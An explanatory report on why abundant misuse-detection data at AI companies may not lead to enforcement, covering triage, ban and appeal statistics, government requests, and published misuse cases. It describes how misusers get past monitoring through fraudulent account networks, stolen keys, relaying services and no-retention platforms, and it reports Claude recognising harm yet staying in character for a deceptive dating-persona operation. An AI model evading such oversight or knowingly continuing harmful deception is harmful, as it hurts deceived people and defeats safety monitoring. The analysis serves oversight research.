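# Why abundant detection data may not produce enforcement against AI misuse

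## The path from a detected misuse to a consequence

Companies that offer AI chatbots use automated systems to scan conversations and accounts for apparent breaches of company rules or the law. When a system finds one, it raises a flag, which security teams and banks call an alert. A flag has no effect on the user until someone reads it, decides what it shows and acts on it. In a serious case, the police may have to repeat those steps. Enforcement means any consequence a user faces for misuse, from a warning or an account ban to prosecution. Where enforcement seems to fall short, the flags may be too unreliable to act on, or companies and police may have good leads that they do not pursue.

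A case can stop at an account suspension. In June 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suspended an account over conversations about gun violence without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the shooter had got around the ban by opening a second account.

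A case in Florida went much further, leading to an arrest and a felony charge. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and added the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human review team read them and contacted law enforcement, and deputies arrested her at home. The woman said she uses AI like a "diary". Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reported that court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message, with an arraignment set for 2 November.

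### Who controls each stage

Between the misuse and the consequence lie seven stages, and control passes from software to company staff and then to the state.

| Stage | Who controls it | What can end a case there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company's automated systems, and users who report others | Nothing and nobody notices the misuse |
| Triage | Safety staff and the software that orders their queue | The flag waits unread |
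| Decision | Trained reviewers, with specialists for serious cases | The reviewer finds no violation, or too little evidence |
| Sanction | The company | The company stops at a warning, or reverses a ban on appeal |
| Referral | The company, within the law | The company judges the risk too low to report |
| Investigation | Police or another authority | Investigators lack time, cannot identify the user, or find no crime |
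| Charge or other outcome | Prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors decline the case, or a court dismisses it |

Published accounts usually cover only part of this path. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into labelling examples, detection and triage, review and appeals, and auditing, all inside the company. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) follows a conversation through detection, review and referral into the courts, but has no separate stage for triage or for the company's own sanctions.

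OpenAI detects misuse with classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports as a source of cases. These reports may matter a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analysis covered production incidents in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much misuse the monitors miss.

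Triage means deciding which flags someone examines, in what order and how closely. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes triage on a large social media platform, where each flagged post enters a queue. Software ranks the posts by how many people will probably see them, how severe the violation probably is and how long a review takes, and the next free reviewer gets the top-ranked post. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI companies have no common standard for triage, and Kath and colleagues describe human reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases.

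OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes staff who read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, ban the account, or pass the case to a deeper investigation that scores the risk against structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases reaches that investigation. Sanction and referral are separate branches from this point, and most of the company's enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user.

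A referral is the company's own decision to report a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI makes one when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". US law permits but does not require disclosure in such an emergency, although Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the relevant statute, the Stored Communications Act, applies directly to chatbot providers. Providers must, however, report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. After a referral, the company has little influence over the outcome, because investigators and prosecutors apply their own tests, under which a conversation that alarmed a reviewer may count for little.

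### Three meanings of "detection data"

A claim that a company has plenty of detection data may refer to the number of flags, their precision, or whether the evidence in them justifies action. A company can easily raise the number by setting its classifiers to react to weaker hints. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse. It depends partly on the base rate, which is how common real misuse is in everything the company monitors. Where misuse is very rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people. Precision also depends on the signal, which is the information in a flag that separates real misuse from innocent activity, and even a large number of flags can carry very little of it.

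Even if a detector is right about every conversation it flags, prosecutors may not be able to use the resulting cases. A user may intend violence without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date, and OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible to allow for this. Some threat statutes also assume that the threat reached, or could reach, another person, and Cheon and colleagues point out that text written only to an AI may not meet that condition.

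Much of the argument over signal and triage comes from confusing these meanings. Two people can describe the same data correctly and still disagree, because one counts the flags and concludes that detection is solved, while the other investigates the resulting reports and finds little to work with.

A model can also be too imprecise for automatic enforcement and still rank content well enough to help human reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could find hateful posts among 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, which trained native speakers had labeled. The models were poor classifiers, since no cut-off score caught most of the hate without also catching large amounts of merely offensive or innocent speech. Yet about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores.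 Hate made up only 0.29% of all tweets, so on those averages fewer than one in twenty tweets in that top slice was hateful. That is far too few for automatic removal, but a reviewer who read only the slice would find hate about fifteen times as often as one who read tweets at random. The same result could therefore be described as a weak signal or as one good enough for triage.

### The binding constraint

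The binding constraint is the stage whose improvement would most increase the number of cases that end in a consequence. It need not be detection, as a hypothetical example shows. A safety team receives 10,000 flags a week, of which 1,000 concern serious misuse, and can review 2,000. If reviewers take the flags in random order, they find about 200 serious cases. If the detection system then produces 20,000 flags of the same quality, the reviewers still find about 200, and the number of serious cases that nobody reads rises from about 800 to 1,800. With the original 10,000 flags, doubling the number of reviewers would let the team find about 400 serious cases. Ranking every serious flag ahead of the rest would let the existing reviewers find all 1,000 in half of their time.

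Software can only rank flags by the information it has, so the improvement in the last figure can reflect better detection as well as better triage. The fault lay in triage if the flags already contained the information needed to rank them and nobody used it, but in detection if the company had to build a better classifier or gather more context to get it. A more precise detector has a similar effect to better ranking. If it dropped 5,000 of the 9,000 flags that are not serious, staff reviewing the rest at random would find 400 cases, twice as many as before.

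The constraint also changes with conditions. Once the ranking is perfect, adding reviewers uncovers no more serious cases. Doubling the flags, which didn't help under random review, would now give the team 2,000 serious cases, exactly as many as it has time to review.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give this comparison a mathematical form. Their setting is a public agency looking for the people most in need of help. The agency can screen a share α of the population, the people it is looking for make up a share β, and its predictions explain a share R² of the variation in need. The value of the system, V, is the fraction of the needy whom the agency screens. The authors then compute a prediction-access ratio, a measure that comes from *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023):

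prediction-access ratio = (gain in V from a small rise in α) ÷ (gain in V from a small rise in R²)

When the ratio is above 1, a step in capacity gains more than an equal step in prediction. The agency should expand capacity as long as the cost of a capacity step, divided by the cost of a prediction step, is below the ratio. Capacity matters far more than prediction when α is far smaller than β. Prediction matters most when R² is close to zero, or when R² is close to 1 and α equals β. Records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers showed much the same pattern, even though they do not fit the model's assumptions.

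Random review corresponds to an R² of zero, so the invented team starts where better prediction helps most. Real teams rarely start there. At an R² of 0.25, the model's formula implies that the team's 2,000 reviews would include about half of the 1,000 serious cases. Doubling the reviewers, which raises α from 0.2 to 0.4, would then lift the share to about three-quarters, while raising R² by the same 0.2 would lift it to about two-thirds. Once a team has even a mediocre ranking, hiring more reviewers can again be the better purchase, depending on what each option costs. The model includes no harm from screening the wrong person. That is reasonable for an offer of help but less so for misuse review, where a stranger reads someone's private conversation.

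Twitter seems to have had too few moderators. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down a ranked list and found that the reported number of moderators would prevent only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Larger teams would prevent much more.

Institutions can also change things other than prediction and review capacity, and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to a wider set of design choices. For AI misuse, the later stages matter too. If the police could investigate only 50 referrals a week, finding 1,000 serious cases instead of 200 might improve the choice of those 50 but would not increase the number of investigations.

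### Four explanations and what they predict

Low enforcement could result from weak signal, triage, incentives or follow-through. These explanations differ in what should happen if detection improves and nothing else changes.

If enforcement is rare because the signal is weak, reviewers and police are willing and able to act but seldom receive anything worth acting on. Better flags should then increase bans, referrals and charges alike. Hiring more reviewers would do little, because they would mostly read more innocent conversations.

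According to the triage explanation, enforcement falls short because reviewers don't reach the good cases in their queue in time. A detector that catches more misuse at the same precision would lengthen the queue but leave the number of consequences about the same. Greater precision would help by saving reviewers' time, but so would adding reviewers or prioritizing existing flags better.

Under the incentives explanation, the company finds serious cases but has reasons not to act on them, such as cost, the loss of paying users or the fear of reporting an innocent person. Better detection would then raise the number of cases that reviewers confirm but barely change the number of sanctions or referrals. A new fine or a lost lawsuit would change those numbers even if detection stayed the same. Some of the Twitter results fit this explanation. Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage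 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely, while the difference for hate was close to zero. Scams may simply be easier to recognise, so the gap does not prove a lack of will. Incentives are also hard to separate from triage here, because a company whose review team is too small has usually chosen to keep it that way.

Follow-through is what happens after a ban or a report: whether police investigate, whether prosecutors bring charges, and whether the banned user stays away. If follow-through is the weak point, better detection should produce more bans and referrals, but investigations and charges would stay near their old level, and many banned users would return under new accounts.

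### Why a low conversion rate proves little

The conversion rate, the share of flags that end in a consequence, is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or even to show that something is wrong. In the invented example, a team that acted on every serious case and made no mistakes would still take no action on 90% of its flags. Flags on a novelist's murder scene or a student's question about a massacre should be dismissed, and Cheon and colleagues warn that referral can expose people to investigation when they have only confided dangerous thoughts to a machine. A high rate can also be a bad sign, because a company that flagged only the most blatant misuse would act on nearly every flag and miss everything else.

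For AI companies, the rate at which flags lead to bans is mostly unknown. Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, but not the number of flags.

A more useful figure would be the share of serious misuse, flagged or not, that leads to a consequence. Tonneau and colleagues could estimate something close to this because they labelled a representative sample of tweets without relying on Twitter's own flags. They found that 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. Outsiders cannot draw such a sample from private chatbot conversations. The companies could draw one by having reviewers read a random selection of unflagged conversations, but each reading would intrude on someone who had given no cause for it.

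## How AI companies monitor users and what they report doing

Outsiders cannot sample private conversations, so most of what they know about enforcement comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they monitor users, and both publish some counts every six months. Their descriptions list the steps in order but give few numbers, and the counts mostly cover later events, such as bans and government requests for data.

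### From a flag to a decision

Some of OpenAI's detection tools leave reviewers more to decide than others. A hash match leaves little doubt because somebody has already identified the file as illegal. A flag from a classifier or reasoning model is less certain because nobody has assessed the text before. Some cases begin without a flag because OpenAI also has investigators who look for particular kinds of abuse. Its EU transparency report for 2024 gives scams as an example.

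OpenAI's reviewers read flagged messages in context because its software can detect signs of concern but miss what the user meant. OpenAI limits how much user information these reviewers can see. If a reviewer finds a serious enough offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the same person holds, and tries to stop that person from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and a human reviewer decides the outcome.

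Users can also lose an account by accumulating violations. The 2024 report describes an automated system that records each account's violations, sends warnings, and can lead to termination if the misuse continues. Staff have typically judged the individual violations that the system counts.

It is unclear how thorough this review is. Read literally, OpenAI's 2026 description means that trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation, though they may also "deprioritize" a case. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags or reviewers, so staff might read a flagged case carefully, glance at it for a few seconds or leave it until later.

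There is equally little information on accuracy. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services moderate content, calls for companies to report indicators of how often their automated moderation is wrong. In the 2024 report, OpenAI responded that experts regularly check its reviewers' work. For the software that moderates GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build, it reported a 42% improvement in "area under precision recall curve", which summarises how well a detector keeps its precision as it catches more of the misuse. Readers can infer little about the number of errors without the starting value, since a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 are both about 42%. The figure is also for a content filter, and OpenAI gave no error rate for account bans.

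In September 2025, outside researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI replied to one within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports concerned ChatGPT's own output rather than misuse by another user, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying. Still, this is some reason to doubt that every report gets prompt attention.

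### Anthropic's two kinds of enforcement

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a specific type of violation. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware. Such a block may prevent harm without adding to the number of bans.

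A specialist team handles more serious cases, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides its work into six steps. The team detects suspicious activity through its own tools, the enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. It investigates what the user was doing, tries to work out who is behind it, and bans the accounts involved. It then uses the findings to improve the classifiers, and shares them with governments and other companies where relevant. These steps suit organised operations such as hacking campaigns, whereas OpenAI's account of April 2026 is mainly about judging whether one person may turn violent. The difference is partly in what each company chose to describe, since the Florida arrest shows that Anthropic also has reviewers who handle threats of violence.

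Most of Anthropic's bans cannot have involved an investigation like this. The 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. At five minutes per account, reviewing them all would have taken about 950,000 hours, or half a year's work for more than 900 full-time staff. Almost certainly, either software made most of the decisions or people made them in large batches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar approach to networks of fake accounts, in which the company tries to trace the accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group instead of banning them one at a time.

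Mistaken enforcement can also affect many accounts at once. In April 2026 Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Employees lost access to data and daily work processes without a clear explanation or warning, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026).

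### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year since mid-2024. The last two columns below are calculated from those numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
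| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans. Someone whom Anthropic banned by mistake may not know about appeals or may find it easier to open another account, while some people who broke the rules will appeal anyway. The success rate covers only people who appealed, who probably differ from other banned users. For example, a paying customer with years of saved work has much more reason to appeal than a fraudster with many spare accounts. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal or give a guilty user a second chance.

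The figures are therefore compatible with very different error rates. If the 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 corrected every mistake, about 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If bans that users did not appeal were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number could lie outside that range.

The overall rate may also differ from the rate for ordinary users. Suppose 10 million of the banned accounts were fakes whose owners never appealed. All 398,000 appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million accounts. More than a quarter of those users would have appealed, and 3% would have won. Anthropic could settle much of this uncertainty by having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed.

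The success rate of appeals more than tripled between the last two periods, while the share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed. Anthropic's automated bans may have become less accurate, or its appeal reviewers more lenient. A few large batches of mistaken bans could also explain the increase.

### What the total contains and why it grew

The 11.4 million banned accounts include bans for breaking Anthropic's Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses, and for breaking its consumer or commercial terms of service or its Supported Region Policy. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, for example, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses it for ordinary work can lose an account, and that ban counts the same as one for writing ransomware. Anthropic publishes no breakdown by policy, so the total is a poor measure of enforcement against dangerous misuse.

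Anthropic has also changed which rules it names on the page. For the first half of 2025, it mentioned only the Usage Policy. By January 2026, when it published the count for the second half of 2025, it was also listing the terms of service and the regional policy. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may have described the same count more fully. Neither can explain the jump in 2026, because the count of 1.45 million already came with the longer list.

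Business growth explains part of the increase in bans. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, so revenue grew about 14-fold in a year. Bans grew about 17-fold over the same period. However, revenue is a loose guide to the number of accounts, since a few large customers can bring in a lot of money and fake accounts may bring in none. Bans also have not risen steadily. Anthropic's earliest published count, for the second half of 2024, was 60% higher than the next one.

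Fake accounts are another likely cause. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced tighter rules that September because companies from restricted countries were still getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Others buy access from resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 such accounts, and new accounts replaced those it banned. A single persistent reseller could therefore add many thousands of bans to the total.

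Even the largest operations that Anthropic has described make up only a small part of its account bans. Fortune (2026) reported that the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. That is about 0.2% of the number of bans in the first half of 2026. If most of the growth in bans comes from fake accounts, most of those accounts must belong to networks that Anthropic has not described individually.

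The login security company Okta found resellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below subscription prices, often by exploiting free trials and credits. Two of the services it examined had fewer than 1,000 users each. Both appeared to reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so closing the accounts behind them might not raise Anthropic's own count of closures.

Identity checks may have contributed too. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some users for a government identity document and a live selfie, and it bans accounts that fail a required check. The checks can also spare users a ban, because people with flagged accounts can use them to contest the flag, according to an Anthropic employee quoted by the Miami Herald. Anthropic has not published how many people passed or failed.

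The count may well rise again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators in August and September, after the period covered by the latest figures.

### A closer look at 832 accounts

Anthropic has published a much more detailed analysis of a small group of banned users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the threat intelligence team had found the accounts. The study included only those with enough detail to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 such actions.

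They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, an account can score highly even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Two-thirds of the users (560) had used Claude to develop malware, while 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a real shift towards more dangerous use but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

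For triage, the most useful results show which features accompanied a high score. Technical skill was a weak guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score (1 is a perfect match), and the number of techniques was no better, at 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Lateral movement was the strongest single marker. Users who attempted it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

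A team that ranked its queue by the number of techniques could therefore have missed its worst case. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of the attack by itself. Anthropic has since begun adjusting its detectors to look for such signs. However, the scores were based on written summaries of what each user had done, and a reviewer deciding which flag to open first has much less information.

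The 832 accounts also provide little evidence about bans in general. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, which is half of the study period, so the study covers fewer than six in every 10,000 bans. Anthropic also banned other users for cyber misuse whom the study doesn't include, so 832 is not the total number of dangerous users. The requirement for detail probably also favoured users who had been active for some time over those whom Anthropic stopped at their first suspicious request.

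### Requests from governments

Government requests for user data give some idea of what happens outside the companies. In a non-content request, a government asks for details such as a name, email address or payment record, often through a subpoena. In a content request, it asks for the conversations or files themselves, usually through a search warrant. In an emergency, the company may hand over data if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

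Such requests are still few but are increasing quickly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests, 75 content requests and 10 emergency requests. It disclosed data in response to 65% of the non-content requests and 83% of the content requests, but only one of the emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, the numbers rose to 620, 146 and 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The page does not give a cause, but more people may have been using ChatGPT, or more police officers may have learned that chat records can serve as evidence.

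Anthropic reported far fewer requests for the second half of 2025, with 20 non-content requests, two content requests and no emergency requests. They covered at most 63 accounts, while the company banned 1.45 million in the same period. The comparison leaves out national security demands, which both companies report separately in broad ranges, and anything Anthropic reported to the police on its own initiative. Police can also get conversations from a suspect's phone or computer.

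Even so, very few bans appear to lead to a police request for data. This is not evidence of police neglect, since most bans may involve no crime. The counts also do not show how often a request results from a company's warning, because police who find ChatGPT on a burglar's seized phone may send the same kind of warrant as police acting on a referral from OpenAI.

### What remains unpublished

The EU reports may fill some of the gaps because they use a standard format. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the accompanying data classify the company's actions by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction, and include user reports and complaints about decisions. These data are more informative than a single total, but they cover only the EU.

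OpenAI's counting methods make its data hard to use for measuring enforcement. It records warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. It also counts each action separately, even when several result from the same piece of content. The median times for broad categories can mislead because OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. If two cases in one subcategory took an hour each and 10,000 in another took 99 hours each, the category would show a median of 50 hours.

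Other companies' EU reports leave out much of their AI business. Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai, its chat service, yet 80% of the users in the 832-account study had misused Claude Code, a programming tool. Google reported in the first half of 2025 on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not on its Gemini chatbot.

Finding the binding constraint would require at least six figures that the companies do not publish in a usable form.

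| Missing figure | What it would help to establish | Nearest published information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | How much work detection creates | None |
| Share of flags that a person reviews | Whether good cases go unread | OpenAI's general description of human review |
| Time from flag to decision | Whether reviewers reach urgent cases in time | Median times in OpenAI's EU data |
| Reasons for bans | How much enforcement concerns dangerous misuse | Violation categories in OpenAI's EU data; Anthropic's 832 accounts |
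| Banned users who return | Whether bans work | Individual cases |
| Results of referrals | Whether police and prosecutors follow up | Government requests, with no link to referrals |

The first three figures are the most useful for distinguishing weak signals from poor triage. In one case that Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Detection failed if nothing flagged the key during that time, but if a flag was waiting in a queue, the company needed more reviewers or a better way to rank flags. Anthropic's account gives the length of the misuse but not the date of the first flag.

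New legal duties may bring more disclosure. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has placed ChatGPT under the strictest level of the DSA, which requires OpenAI to assess every year the risks ChatGPT poses to society. Google already has to report twice a year on its services at that level. But none of the categories OpenAI describes in its EU data counts flags that led to no action, so more frequent reports in the same format would still not show how many flags went unread.

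## Misuse that company monitoring does not see

A complete count of unread flags would still leave out misuse that was never flagged. If most serious misuse is never flagged, better triage would uncover few new cases. This possibility is the best argument that gaps in detection limit enforcement.

### Models that no company watches

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models privately. The developers do not receive the conversations, so no company can flag them or warn the police, and there is no account to ban.

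Outsiders tend to learn about private use only when the same people also use a monitored service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help editing reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to the user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on such campaigns, and teams there had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models. It might never have learned of these campaigns if the user had edited the reports by hand.

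A company may also see someone build a tool but not see anyone use it. Anthropic banned a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who had used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but not the surveillance. Such cases don't show how much misuse happens on private models, but this one suggests that private models had not fully replaced Claude, since the consultant still chose a service that could detect the work.

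### Customers behind other customers

Many people reach a model through another business, such as an app or a reseller. The model's developer then sees the business's account, which may carry requests from many strangers. The developer can correctly flag text from that account and still be unable to tell who wrote it.

Anthropic found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A reviewer who judged the account by its history would have treated several people's work as one person's.

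Sometimes users do not know which model they are using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. The customers thought Kimi was answering. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data on one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could ban Moonshot's accounts but not this user, who had never been its customer.

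Some services keep no record of prompts or answers. Customers can have good reasons to want this, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns. A filter may still block a request as it arrives, but staff cannot later check whether a series of harmless-looking requests was harmful when taken together.

Such a service limited what Anthropic could do about a case in May 2026. Its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic found that the request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a service without data retention. That same month, it banned the accounts it had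 linked to the platform and told other affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's users still reached Claude through partners that kept no records. Anthropic had a flag and acted on it quickly, but it could not see this remaining use.

### Evidence split between companies

A person who uses several companies' products leaves part of the evidence with each. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that using several products was becoming more common. A Russian propaganda operation, for example, had ChatGPT write news scripts and then scene descriptions for a video generator. OpenAI could find the finished videos on TikTok but could not tell whose model had made them.

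Evidence of an operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, was even more scattered. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several social networks, alongside memes that its models had apparently not produced. OpenAI had the plan and the progress report, while the social networks had the posts and the accounts. OpenAI learned that the campaign had launched because the user came back. A refusal does not necessarily create a flag, and OpenAI did not say whether its staff knew of the first request before the second arrived.

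Even a company that handles most of an operation's conversations may not see its purpose. Over two weeks in April 2026, a studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Other companies' models made profile pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part. According to Anthropic, the instructions given to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. However, in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

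If the companies combined their records, several weak signals could add up to a strong one. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among model developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on their models. The companies can't solve this detection problem by adding reviewers, but an investigator with access to all the records might have plenty of evidence.

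### Requests that could be innocent

Much of what criminals and spies ask chatbots to do is ordinary work. OpenAI puts translating text, modifying code and creating websites in a "gray zone", where the same request can be harmless or abusive depending on the context.

A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. Anthropic describes the individual requests as mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A reviewer who read the whole account could have found this purpose in writing, while a classifier given only the supplier searches would have had little evidence of it. A signal can therefore look weak because a company chose to examine too little context, although examining more takes time and intrudes further on innocent users.

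In biology, even the full context may not be enough to identify misuse. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other drugs. The same system could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers in its biological cases intended harm. It also points out that most scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A company cannot learn the purpose of such work from users' conversations if the users do not know it themselves.

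Anthropic banned the venom researcher, and another who was redesigning toxins, for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. Their location was much easier to establish than a plan to make a weapon. It is unclear what Anthropic would have done if the same conversations had come from a country it serves.

### How long the published cases lasted

The attackers who used a stolen customer key for about three weeks appear to have been affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. They used those weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity service. Their activity appeared under the key owner's name, which helped hide them. Anthropic found that in another of the group's attacks, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so reviewing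 a flag the next morning may be too late.

A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 political and media organisations and other entities and getting inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic does not say how it found either of these operations, or whether its systems had flagged the keys earlier. Flags seem plausible, because commands for breaking into a network are more suspicious than a request for a price quote. But security firms issue similar commands when they test their clients' defences, so reviewers may have had reason to dismiss some flags.

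Anthropic does not say how long the Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006 had access to Claude. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took over the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft (2026) had observed that hotel campaign since early May. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* adds that Microsoft saw the attackers using AI as early as February. Neither account shows when they began using Claude. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the group may have had access for weeks or many months.

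In one case, Anthropic may have acted long after the first warning sign. An advertising agency in France used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Its report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the ban must have come at least 11 weeks later. If Anthropic did detect the coordination on 11 September, the delay came after detection, perhaps because investigators needed time to trace the whole network. However, that may only be the day the articles appeared, and Anthropic may have noticed them later.

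So the chikungunya case is the only one of these in which a flag clearly existed, and staff acted on it. For the others, Anthropic could show which stage failed by giving the dates of the first flag, the first human review and the ban. These dates would reveal little about how its detectors work.

### What companies share

Companies sometimes start investigations because of outside tips rather than their own monitoring. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its report this way. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, provided the lead on propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user who was writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites and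 had also experimented with Google's Gemini.

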